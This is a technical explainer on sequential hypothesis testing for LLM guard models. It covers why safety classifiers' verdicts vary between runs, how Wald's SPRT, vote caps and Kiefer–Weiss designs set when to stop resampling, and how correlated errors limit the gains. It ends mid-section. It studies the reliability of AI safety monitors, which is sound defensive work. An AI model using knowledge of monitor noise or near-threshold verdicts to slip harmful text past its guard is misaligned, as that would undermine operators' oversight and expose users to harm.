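# Sequential hypothesis testing for LLM safety classifiers: when to stop sampling a noisy guard model

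## Why a guard model's verdict can change between runs

Many operators of AI chatbots run a second model, called a guard model, beside the main one to catch harmful text. The guard model can call the same text unsafe on one run and safe on the next. An operator who distrusts a single answer can ask again before blocking or allowing the text, but each further answer takes time and money, so the operator needs a rule for when to stop. Sequential hypothesis testing is a family of statistical methods for deciding this, in which the analyst examines data as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the sample size beforehand.

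Engineers call this second model a guard model, a guardrail or a safety classifier. It reads a prompt or a response and returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard are two open examples. A guard model can screen the user's request once, before the main model answers, or it can screen the answer, which leaves it less time. Na (2026) points out in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that a user may have read a harmful answer before a guard that waits for the complete text can judge it, so a response guard has to work while the answer is still streaming.

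A guard model can err by blocking a harmless text (a false block) or allowing a harmful one (a miss). The target rate of false blocks among harmless texts is α, and the target rate of misses among harmful texts is β. Operators usually keep α small because most of their users ask for nothing harmful, and a filter that keeps interrupting them is of little use.

### The flag probability and what moves it

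For a given guard model and text x, the flag probability p(x) is the chance that one run returns "unsafe". Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes chatbots in the same way, treating each run on a fixed prompt and temperature as an independent trial with its own failure probability. If p(x) is 0 or 1, the verdict never changes, and if it is 0.5, both verdicts are equally likely. The flag probability does not directly measure whether the text is harmful. For example, a guard model may flag a harmless crime story on every run, so that p(x) is 1 even though every verdict is wrong.

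The most familiar source of variation is sampling temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature T divides the scores before that conversion. Suppose the verdict is a single token and the score for "unsafe" exceeds the score for "safe" by d. Then, leaving other tokens aside,

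p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

If a text has p(x) = 0.8 at T = 1, the odds of a flag are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1 and raises p(x) to 0.94. As T approaches zero, the guard model flags the text on every run. Lowering the temperature makes the verdict more consistent but not more accurate. For example, a harmless text with p(x) = 0.6 at T = 1 would also be flagged every time.

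*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much temperature affects the consistency of chatbots' refusals, though not of guard verdicts. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts under five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 5–12% of prompts received more than one label across the seeds at temperature zero, and 13–24% did at temperature 1.0. Some of these label changes came from the judge rather than the chatbot.

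A second source is written reasoning. Some guard models write out a chain of thought before the verdict, and because they sample the chain token by token, two runs can follow different arguments to different conclusions. Writing r for a chain, the flag probability becomes an average over all the chains the model might produce:

p(x) = Σ P(r | x) · P("unsafe" | x, r), summed over r.

Some variation remains at temperature zero, even though always taking the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) should remove both kinds of randomness. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast routines on graphics processors choose the order of addition according to the shape of the computation, which depends on how many requests the server handles together.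 If the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can swap them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), following earlier work in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, identifies varying batch size as the largest source of this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that even when the computation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, a user cannot control which batch a request lands in. Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem, but using serving software whose results do not depend on the batch does. SGLang, an open serving system, now offers such a mode.

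*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test that ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding in five batch settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo run at token 58, while the other three batches matched the solo run. With only one prompt, the test shows that batching can change the output but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into entirely different chains of thought. A guard model that answers in one token has only one place where a near-tie between tokens can flip, while the reasoning guard that Na timed writes about 238 tokens per verdict and so has many more.

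### Measured variation

Most of the measurements come from judge models, which make similar decisions to guard models but grade outputs for an evaluation instead of filtering live traffic. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) re-ran eleven judge models at temperature zero on 2,303 pairs of chatbot answers, asking which answer was safer. GPT-4 Turbo changed its choice between runs on 5.7% of pairs, Llama 3 70B on 4.2% and GPT-4o on 3.1%. The other eight changed on 1.6% or fewer, and only Mixtral 8x7B never changed. The paper offers the explanation given above, that batching noise can change the result when scores are nearly tied. The changes largely cancelled out in the totals, where no chatbot's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points, but a filter doesn't benefit from this because it has to decide on each text separately. Guard models may also face fewer near-ties, since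 they classify a single text instead of comparing two answers that may be equally safe.

Closer to the guard's job is the test by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where each judge read the record of an AI agent's actions together with a safety policy and returned "safe" or "unsafe". They ran the identical prompt three times at temperature zero and counted the pairs of runs that disagreed:

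| Judge | Disagreeing pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% |

The larger GPT model was barely more consistent than the small one. These rates may be higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because half the cases sampled from one of the two benchmarks were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the full set. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, since GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent on the other benchmark, whose records are shorter and more formulaic.

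Some models' verdicts rarely change between runs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same saved outputs five times. The five verdicts were unanimous for 98.67% of outputs, and the minority share averaged 0.35%, which implies that roughly two thirds of the split cases went four to one. They note that this shows repeatability, not agreement with human labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of general-purpose judges, supports this caution. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across reruns of one benchmark but reversed 19% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

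*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested text-only guard models that reason before giving a verdict, and found that resampling the reasoning chain changed the majority verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na's later study of guards that read text and images sampled five chains per input. Two independent chains disagreed 2.5% of the time on text and 7.8% of the time on images. Na reads both results as a sign that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the chain. Reasoning can vary without changing the decision. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), 100 moderation cases were run 1,000 times each at temperature 0.1, and no decision changed, although the reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half of the cases.

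An average disagreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across texts. Two runs on a text with flag probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A 2.5% average could mean that every text has a flag probability about 0.013 away from 0 or 1, or that 95% of texts never flip and the other 5% are flagged half the time. The evidence favours something closer to the second case. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare answers of similar quality on 29 tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1.0. On average 13.6% of runs went against the majority, but the two models' medians were only 4% and 6%. Each model was perfectly consistent on at least eight tasks, and verdicts on a few tasks split almost evenly. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. The order of the two answers was randomised on each run, so some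 of this instability is position bias rather than sampling noise. In Larsen's refusal data, too, most prompts were fully stable and a minority varied. If guard models behave the same way, repeated sampling is useful for only a small part of the traffic.

### When one pass is enough

If the verdict is a single token, the operator doesn't need to sample it. One forward pass (one run through the network) gives the scores of both labels, and the formula above turns them into the flag probability p(x), which the operator can compare directly with a threshold. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) take the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard this way in *Unread or Unenforced?*, counting a text as blocked when the "unsafe" label scores higher than the "safe" one. Drawing seven verdicts at p(x) = 0.8 would only estimate that probability, with a standard error of about 0.15.

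The label probabilities have to be read at the token position where the verdict appears. One of the two guards emits two line breaks before its verdict, and when Zhang and colleagues read the scores at the first position, they got a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. To catch this error, they add up the probabilities of the two label tokens. A sum well below one means the software is reading the wrong position. Numerical noise also changes these probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared token probabilities across repeated runs of four open models and found noticeable shifts for values between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller ones near 0 and 1. A text that scores close to the threshold can therefore still fall on either side of it in different runs.

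Sampling becomes necessary when the verdict follows a sampled chain of reasoning. The label probability at the end of one chain is P("unsafe" | x, r) for that chain alone, and p(x) is the average over chains. Na found that 99.8% of these end-of-chain scores were at zero or one, so the score adds little to the verdict and leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. In Na's text study, with false blocks held to 1%, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful texts, against 44.8% for a small classifier that outputs a graded probability in one pass. Running several chains and counting the flags gives intermediate values for texts on which the chains disagree.

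The other case is a closed interface, where the provider returns the verdict but not the token probabilities. An outside user can then learn about p(x) only by querying the model repeatedly with x.

### The fixed vote

The example used from here on is a guard model that, in one run, flags a harmful text with probability 0.8 and a harmless text with probability 0.1. The operator wants at most 1% false blocks (α = 0.01) and at most 5% misses (β = 0.05). Two runs would disagree 32% of the time on the harmful text and 18% on the harmless one. These rates are well above the averages just reported, so the example represents the contested minority of texts better than it represents all traffic. The calculation also treats runs on one text as independent, so it leaves out mistakes that all the runs share.

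The simplest design fixes the number of verdicts n in advance and blocks if at least k of them are flags. The probability of a block is the binomial sum

P(block) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose j runs out of n. Setting p = 0.1 gives the false-block rate, and one minus the sum at p = 0.8 gives the miss rate.

| Verdicts (n) | Block at (k) | False blocks | Misses |
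|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.13% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% |

No vote of six or fewer verdicts meets both targets, including the combinations of n and k left out of the table. Five verdicts come close but miss slightly too often. Six fail one target or the other, depending on k, and could meet both only if the filter chose at random, with a suitable probability, whether to block when exactly three verdicts were flags. Seven verdicts, with a block at four or more flags, meet both targets comfortably.

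The guard in *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes a majority vote over several reasoning passes. It checks proposals put to decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote on code to execute, for code that does not match the description. On 144 labelled proposals, going from one pass to three raised the share of malicious proposals caught from 93.2% to 97.7%, and five or seven passes brought no further improvement. The whole gain came from two borderline proposals, which fits the pattern of a few unstable texts among many stable ones.

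Another rule is to block a text if any run flags it. Misses become rare as the number of runs n grows, because a harmful text gets through only when every run passes it, which happens with probability 0.2^n. But the false-block rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that the guard flags a harmless text in one run, and it rises from 10% after one run to 19% after two, 27% after three and 52% after seven. To keep false blocks within 1% over seven runs, p would have to be about 0.14% or lower. Blocking only when all seven runs flag the text would instead miss 79% of harmful texts.

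The seven-verdict vote meets its targets but always takes seven runs, often continuing after the result is decided. With the harmful text, the first four runs all return "unsafe" 41% of the time, which guarantees a block. With the harmless text, the first four all return "safe" 66% of the time, and the remaining three runs can't produce the four flags needed for a block.

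## The sequential probability ratio test

An operator can shorten the seven-verdict vote without changing any of its decisions by stopping as soon as four verdicts agree. In the running example, this lowers the average to 4.4 verdicts on the harmless text and 4.9 on the harmful text. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) usually stops even sooner, because it ends sampling once the evidence is strong enough, even if further verdicts could have reversed the vote.

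The test came out of weapons testing. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs over a fixed number of paired firings, and Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often tell which design was better long before the last round. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, partly solved the problem and then took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the resulting test, and *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved it optimal.

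### How the test works

The SPRT compares two hypotheses about a text's flag probability: it equals p₀ if the text is harmless and p₁ if the text is harmful. In the running example p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.8. After n verdicts, of which u are flags, the likelihood ratio is

L = (p₁/p₀)^u · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − u).

An "unsafe" verdict is eight times as probable on the harmful text as on the harmless one, so it multiplies L by 8. A "safe" verdict multiplies L by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the filter only has to keep a running score:

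1. Start the score at 0.
2. Draw a verdict. Add ln 8 = 2.08 if it is "unsafe" and ln(2/9) = −1.50 if it is "safe".
3. Block the text if the score has reached the upper threshold, ln A. Allow it if the score has reached the lower threshold, ln B. Otherwise go back to step 2.

### Where the thresholds come from

Wald's thresholds follow from a short argument. Call the test's actual false-block rate α′ and its actual miss rate β′. Every sequence of verdicts that ends in a block has a likelihood ratio of at least A, which means that it is at least A times as probable on a harmful text as on a harmless one. Adding up all these sequences gives the total probability of a block on each kind of text, so

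1 − β′ ≥ A · α′.

The same reasoning for the sequences that end with the text allowed gives

β′ ≤ B · (1 − α′).

If the likelihood ratio always landed exactly on a threshold, both inequalities would be equalities. Putting in the target rates and solving gives

ln A = ln((1 − β)/α) and ln B = ln(β/(1 − α)).

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the upper threshold is ln 95 = 4.55 and the lower one is ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99.

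These formulas are approximate because the score moves in jumps. Two straight flags bring it to 4.16, just short of the upper threshold, and a third takes it to 6.24, well past it. Statisticians call this excess overshoot. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a case without overshoot, in which each observation multiplies the likelihood ratio by either t or 1/t. If the guard model flagged 90% of runs on the harmful text and 10% on the harmless one, every verdict would move the score up or down by ln 9. With thresholds at whole multiples of ln 9, the score would always land on them exactly, and the test would stop once one verdict led the other by a fixed number.

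The thresholds depend only on the target error rates, while the quality of the guard model determines the size of the steps. Cutting the false-block target from 1% to 0.1% raises the upper threshold by ln 10 = 2.30. The score on the harmful text rises by 1.36 per verdict on average, so blocking it takes about 1.7 more verdicts, and harmless texts are hardly affected. Cutting the miss target tenfold moves the lower threshold down by the same amount and adds about two verdicts to each harmless text. For a filter whose traffic is mostly harmless, a stricter miss target therefore adds many more verdicts overall than a stricter false-block target.

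Wald argued that using the approximate thresholds could not noticeably raise either error rate, and that the only possible drawback was needing more observations. In a QuantEcon simulation, the error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, far below the targets of 5% and 10%. The simulated tests averaged only 1.6 observations, so a single observation often moved the score far past a threshold.

But the formulas do not guarantee both targets. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives the exact limits, which are α/(1 − β) for the false-block rate, β/(1 − α) for the miss rate, and α + β for their sum. In the running example, false blocks could therefore reach 1.05% or misses 5.05%, but not both. An operator who needs a guarantee on each rate can use the thresholds ln(1/α) = 4.61 and ln β = −3.00 instead. In this example, they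 stop at the same points as Wald's for the first 15 verdicts, so the guarantee requires almost no extra sampling.

Fischer and Ramdas also propose a way to avoid the extra observations that overshoot causes. They multiply the likelihood ratio at each step by a factor of at least one, as large as the error guarantees allow. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this method needed fewer observations than the SPRT with Wald's approximate thresholds. They recommend the ordinary SPRT wherever its exact thresholds are known. A guard model's verdicts take only two values and the tests are short, so an operator can calculate the exact error rates for any pair of thresholds and has little need for the correction.

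### The running example in full

Two straight "safe" verdicts bring the score to −3.01, just past the lower threshold, and the filter allows the text. It blocks the text after three straight flags. If the first verdicts are mixed, it keeps sampling. For up to eight verdicts, the complete rule is that the filter allows the text after no flags in two verdicts, one in five, or two in seven, and blocks it after three flags in three or four verdicts, four in six, or five in eight. An operator can store this rule as a small table so that the filter doesn't have to calculate scores as it runs.

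To find the error rates, count the sequences of verdicts that reach each stopping point without having stopped earlier, then multiply each count by the probability of one such sequence. For example, three sequences lead to a block at three flags in four verdicts, since the single "safe" can come first, second or third. (If it came fourth, the test would already have stopped.) On the harmless text each has probability 0.1³ · 0.9, which adds 0.27 percentage points to the false-block rate. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, give an equivalent recursion for yes/no data that works backwards from the last permitted observation. The totals are:

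| Rule | False blocks | Misses | Average verdicts, harmless | Average verdicts, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven verdicts, always | 0.27% | 3.3% | 7 | 7 |
| Seven-verdict vote, stopped once decided | 0.27% | 3.3% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| SPRT | 0.43% | 4.4% | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The SPRT uses 61% fewer verdicts than the full vote on the harmless text and 45% fewer on the harmful one. Part of the saving comes from its higher error rates, which are still within the targets, and part comes from not finishing votes that are already decided. Compared with the vote that stops early, the SPRT uses 39% and 22% fewer verdicts, respectively.

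Some tests run much longer than average. On the harmless text, 81% of tests end after two verdicts, but 1.3% need more than seven. On the harmful text, 86% end within four and 5.5% need more than seven. Nearly all of the 4.4% miss rate comes from the 4% of tests on the harmful text that stop after two straight "safe" verdicts.

### Wald's formulas for the average

Wald also found a way to estimate the expected sample number without counting sequences. The average final score equals the average number of verdicts multiplied by the average step, a result now known as Wald's identity. It holds even though the verdicts themselves determine when the test stops. If overshoot is ignored, the final score is either ln A or ln B, and the target error rates give the probability of each. Writing E₀ and E₁ for averages on harmless and harmful texts, N for the number of verdicts and Z for one step of the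 score, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the resulting formulas:

E₀(N) ≈ (α · ln A + (1 − α) · ln B) / E₀(Z)

E₁(N) ≈ ((1 − β) · ln A + β · ln B) / E₁(Z)

The average step is 0.1 · 2.08 − 0.9 · 1.50 = −1.15 on the harmless text and 0.8 · 2.08 − 0.2 · 1.50 = 1.36 on the harmful text. The formulas therefore give averages of 2.5 and 3.1 verdicts, compared with exact averages of 2.7 and 3.9.

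Overshoot explains almost all of the gap. When the harmful text ends in a block, the final score averages 5.65, which is 1.10 above the threshold. At 1.36 per verdict, covering that distance takes about 0.8 of a verdict. The prediction for the harmless text is closer because two "safe" verdicts happen to bring the score only 0.02 past the lower threshold. An overshoot of this size would barely matter in a test lasting hundreds of observations, but for a guard model that needs three or four verdicts, it changes the estimated number of verdicts by a fifth.

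### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Let an SPRT with B < 1 < A have an actual false-block rate of α′ and an actual miss rate of β′. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other rule for deciding between the same two hypotheses has a smaller expected sample number, on either harmless or harmful texts, if neither of its error rates is higher than the SPRT's. The result covers votes of fixed size and rules that use randomness to decide when to stop.

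The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this result unexpectedly strong. No rule with equally low error rates can use fewer verdicts on average than the SPRT on harmful texts, even by using more on harmless ones, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped.

The theorem depends on three conditions:

- Both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each gives a single exact flag probability. "The flag probability is 0.8" is simple, while "the flag probability is above 0.5" is not.
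- The verdicts on one text are independent and all have the same flag probability. Errors that recur across runs violate this condition.
- The operator knows both flag probabilities and uses them to calculate the steps.

The comparison also uses the test's achieved error rates rather than its targets. In the running example, the SPRT has a false-block rate of 0.43% against a permitted 1%, so a quicker test with a higher false-block rate could still meet both targets. However, lowering the upper threshold leaves little room to find such a test. If the threshold were low enough to block after two straight flags, that sequence alone would produce a false-block rate of 1%, and other sequences would push the rate over the target.

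### When the flag probability lies between the assumed values

Real texts do not all have a flag probability of 0.1 or 0.8, but values outside that range cause no difficulty. A text that the guard model never flags takes two verdicts, one that it always flags takes three, and a harmless text with a flag probability of 0.01 takes 2.06 on average. If verdicts on most traffic are this stable, as measurements of repeated runs suggest, the test will typically need fewer verdicts than the averages in the example.

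Intermediate flag probabilities take more verdicts. At a flag probability of 0.42, the average step is zero because the upward steps are larger but less frequent than the downward ones, so the score reaches a threshold only by chance. The exact average peaks at about 5.9 verdicts near a flag probability of 0.46, where about a quarter of tests need more than seven verdicts and one in twenty needs more than 15. The filter blocks a little under half of the texts at this peak, so it uses the most verdicts where its final decision is least predictable.

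In this example, the worst average number of samples stays below seven, but it may exceed seven for a guard model that separates harmful from harmless texts less well. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the expected sample number can exceed the sample size of the equivalent fixed test at some values between the two hypotheses. More generally, *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) states that the test's efficiency is highly sensitive to a mismatch between the assumed distributions and the true one.

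### Putting a cap on the number of verdicts

The SPRT ends with probability one, but no fixed number of verdicts is always enough. A live filter has a time limit, so an operator will usually cap the number of verdicts, which statisticians call truncating the test. If the score is still between the thresholds at the cap, the filter must still block or allow the text. A common rule, described in TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, is to block the text if the score is positive, meaning that the verdicts favour the harmful hypothesis, and to allow it otherwise.

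A forced decision can turn a correct outcome into an error. Some harmless texts are blocked because their score is positive at the cap, but would have ended below the lower threshold if sampling had continued. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) reproduces Wald's bound on the increase in error rates. The false-block rate rises by at most the probability that a harmless text reaches the cap undecided with a positive score. The miss rate rises by at most the probability that a harmful text reaches the cap undecided with a score of zero or below.

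For the running example, with Wald's thresholds and the sign rule, the exact results are:

| Cap | False blocks | Misses | Average verdicts, harmless | Average verdicts, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78% | 7.8% | 2.57 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 1.29% | 5.0% | 2.62 | 3.69 |
| 7 | 1.74% | 4.4% | 2.68 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 0.62% | 4.7% | 2.69 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 0.47% | 4.6% | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| None | 0.43% | 4.4% | 2.73 | 3.87 |

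A cap of eight meets both targets, but a cap of seven puts false blocks well over 1%. Three flags in seven verdicts give a score of 0.22, which is barely positive, so the filter blocks on very weak evidence. Allowing those texts instead would reduce false blocks to 0.50% but raise misses to 6.0%. An operator limited to seven verdicts would do better to use the ordinary vote, stopping once the outcome is decided, or to search for thresholds designed for that cap.

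TU Berlin suggests that a cap of at least twice the expected sample number under the harmful hypothesis usually has a negligible effect. Twice 3.87 is 7.7, so the example roughly fits this rule, although a cap of eight still raises false blocks by almost half. With so few verdicts, the outcome depends on which combinations fall near zero, so calculating the error rates for each possible cap is safer.

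The test capped at eight also uses slightly fewer verdicts than the uncapped one while meeting the same error targets. This does not contradict the optimality theorem, because the capped test makes more errors of both kinds. It still meets the targets because overshoot had left the uncapped test's error rates below them.

### Limiting the worst-case average

A cap limits how many samples a test can take. Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed a related problem in 1957. They sought the test that minimizes the largest expected sample number across all possible flag probabilities, among tests that meet given error targets at the two hypotheses.

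The Kiefer–Weiss test gives up some efficiency at the two assumed values to avoid long runs when the true value lies between them. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) illustrates this with coin flips. The SPRT's thresholds stay constant, while the Kiefer–Weiss test requires less confidence as the sample grows. An early decision requires strong evidence, but a small imbalance is enough after many inconclusive flips.

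Running two one-sided tests at once comes close to the solution for strict error targets. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Gary Lorden introduced a third flag probability between p₀ and p₁ and compared each of the original hypotheses with it. The filter blocks the text if the evidence against p₀ reaches its threshold first, and allows it if the evidence against p₁ does. A text with an intermediate flag probability fits neither original hypothesis, so both measures of evidence tend to grow and one of them soon reaches its threshold. The ordinary SPRT compares the two hypotheses only with each other, so when both fit equally badly, its score does not, on average, move toward either threshold.

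For yes/no data, Novikov and colleagues calculated the solution numerically. They picked an intermediate probability, found the test that minimized a weighted sum of the error rates and the average length at that probability, and adjusted the probability until the average length peaked there. Their results for hypotheses of 0.1 and 0.2 illustrate the case of a guard model that separates texts poorly. The averages and percentiles are for the intermediate probability at which the Kiefer–Weiss test takes longest on average.

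| Target for both errors | Fixed sample | SPRT average | Kiefer–Weiss average | SPRT 99th percentile | Kiefer–Weiss 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 107 | 95 | 410 | 205 |
| 1% | 272 | 259 | 199 | 1,007 | 364 |
| 0.1% | 479 | 583 | 364 | 2,280 | 592 |

At the strictest target, the SPRT is slower on average than taking the fixed sample, and one test in a hundred takes almost five times as long. The Kiefer–Weiss test avoids most of this. But Novikov and colleagues caution that the worst-case average has limited practical importance, since either decision is about equally likely at that point. They consider performance at the two hypotheses more important, and when the error targets are nearly equal, their test still needs 1.8 to 2.4 times fewer observations at those hypotheses than the fixed sample.

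Fauss and colleagues take the idea further by limiting the average number of observations under every distribution of the data, including those in which observations depend on one another. This requirement is so strict that, if the stopping rule uses no randomness, the best test has a fixed sample size. A rule that sometimes stops at random can do better, because stopping early in some runs allows extra observations in others.

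For the guard model in the running example, an ordinary cap on the number of verdicts is probably enough. Limiting the SPRT to eight verdicts reduces its worst-case average from 5.9 verdicts to about 4.7, and both error targets still hold. The more elaborate designs are worthwhile when the two flag probabilities are close together and a test can run to hundreds of verdicts.

### ConSol: stopping when a model's answers agree

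*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies the SPRT to the related problem of when to stop sampling a language model's solutions to a mathematics question. Self-consistency, a common way to improve accuracy on such questions, samples many solutions, typically 40 to 64, and takes the most frequent final answer. ConSol stops earlier by testing whether the most frequent answer is more common than the second most frequent. It counts only the samples that gave one of these two answers and compares two hypotheses about the leader's share of them: 0.5, meaning a tie, and 0.5001.

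They compared the method with self-consistency at 40 samples, using two OpenAI models on three sets of questions:

| Questions and model | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini (low effort) | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini (medium effort) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini (high effort) | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini (low effort) | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
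| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

Accuracy stayed about the same in most rows, while token use fell by 64–89%. The ten-point gain in the first row is three questions, since AIME 2024 has only 30. Lee and colleagues attribute it to ConSol's higher limit of 256 samples, which let it continue on questions where the answers varied widely. Adaptive Consistency, an earlier method that stops when a Bayesian estimate of confidence is high enough, cut token use by 48–83% on the same tests. All these reductions are relative to a large fixed sample, and an 85% reduction still leaves the equivalent of about six full answers per question.

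With α = 0.05 and β = 0.949976, ConSol amounts to stopping when one answer is three ahead of the runner-up. That lead is enough to reach the upper threshold, and the lower threshold is out of reach within 256 samples. Lee and colleagues present control of false positives as an advantage over Adaptive Consistency, but these settings remove it. The upper limit that Fischer and Ramdas give for the false-positive rate, α/(1 − β), is 99.95% here. If two answers were equally common, one of them would pull three ahead after nine samples on average, and ConSol would declare it the winner. This does little harm when the aim is only to choose an answer, but a safety filter could not rely on the nominal 5% false-positive rate.

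The lead-of-three rule works well for the guard model in the running example. If the filter stops when "unsafe" or "safe" is three verdicts ahead, false blocks fall to 0.14% and misses to 1.5%, and the filter needs an average of 3.7 verdicts on the harmless text and 4.8 on the harmful one. This is more accurate and slightly quicker than the seven-verdict vote that stops once the outcome is decided. The SPRT is quicker still because it gives more weight to a flag, which is stronger evidence than a "safe" verdict for this guard model, and because its error rates are closer to the permitted limits.

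## Errors that repeated sampling cannot remove

The SPRT in the running example assumes that the guard model flags each harmless text with probability 10% and each harmful text with probability 80%. In practice, the flag probability differs from text to text, and when the guard model consistently misclassifies a text, further runs only repeat the mistake. Repeated sampling can determine whether the guard model usually flags a text, but not whether the text is harmful.

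### Independent runs, correlated verdicts

Fresh runs on one text x are independent, and each flags the text with the same probability, p(x). But p(x) is unknown and varies between texts, so a flag on the first run is evidence that p(x) is high, which makes a second flag more likely. Across all harmless texts, verdicts on the same text are therefore correlated, even though they are independent given p(x).

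Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between texts. If m is the average flag probability in a class of texts, then

ρ = Var(p(x)) / (m(1 − m)).

When ρ is 0, all texts in the class have the same flag probability. When it is 1, the guard model never changes its verdict on any text. The average of n verdicts on one text tells the operator as much about the class average m as this number of independent verdicts:

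effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of independent verdicts tends to 1/ρ. Extra runs average out the randomness of single runs but do not reduce the differences between texts. With ρ = 1/3, four verdicts are worth two independent ones, and no number of verdicts is worth more than three independent ones. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, point out that the formula describes the variance of an average and does not limit every possible method.

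High consistency between runs implies a high ρ, the correlation between their verdicts. If an average run flags a share m of a class of texts, and two runs disagree on a share D of that class, then ρ = 1 − D/(2m(1 − m)). For example, if a guard model flags 10% of harmless texts in an average run and two runs disagree on 2.5% of them, ρ is about 0.86, and unlimited runs are equivalent to about 1.16 independent verdicts.

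Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that correlation also changes what a sequential test establishes. In their setting, a language model answers the same question many times, and the test certifies a chosen answer once the evidence shows that the model gives it more than half the time. There are two null hypotheses the test might reject:

- The realized null concerns one question. It states that the model gives the chosen answer to this question at most half the time.
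- The population null concerns the average. It states that, across all questions of this kind, the model gives its chosen answer at most half the time.

The realized null and the population null coincide only when ρ is 0. The usual test keeps its nominal error rate for the realized null, without the analyst needing to know ρ, but it doesn't guarantee that rate for the population null. In one simulation where the population null was true, 37% of the questions had a chosen answer with a real majority. The test certified 32% of all questions, although it wrongly rejected a true realized null only 0.5% of the time.

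They then measured ρ on two sets of mathematics problems, with Claude Haiku 4.5 answering each problem 30 times. They used the first 10 answers to choose an answer and the other 20 to test it.

| | GSM8K (school problems) | AIME (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 300 | 150 |
| ρ | 0.435 | 0.480 |
| Limit of the effective sample size | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Average share of runs giving the chosen answer | 98% | 42% |

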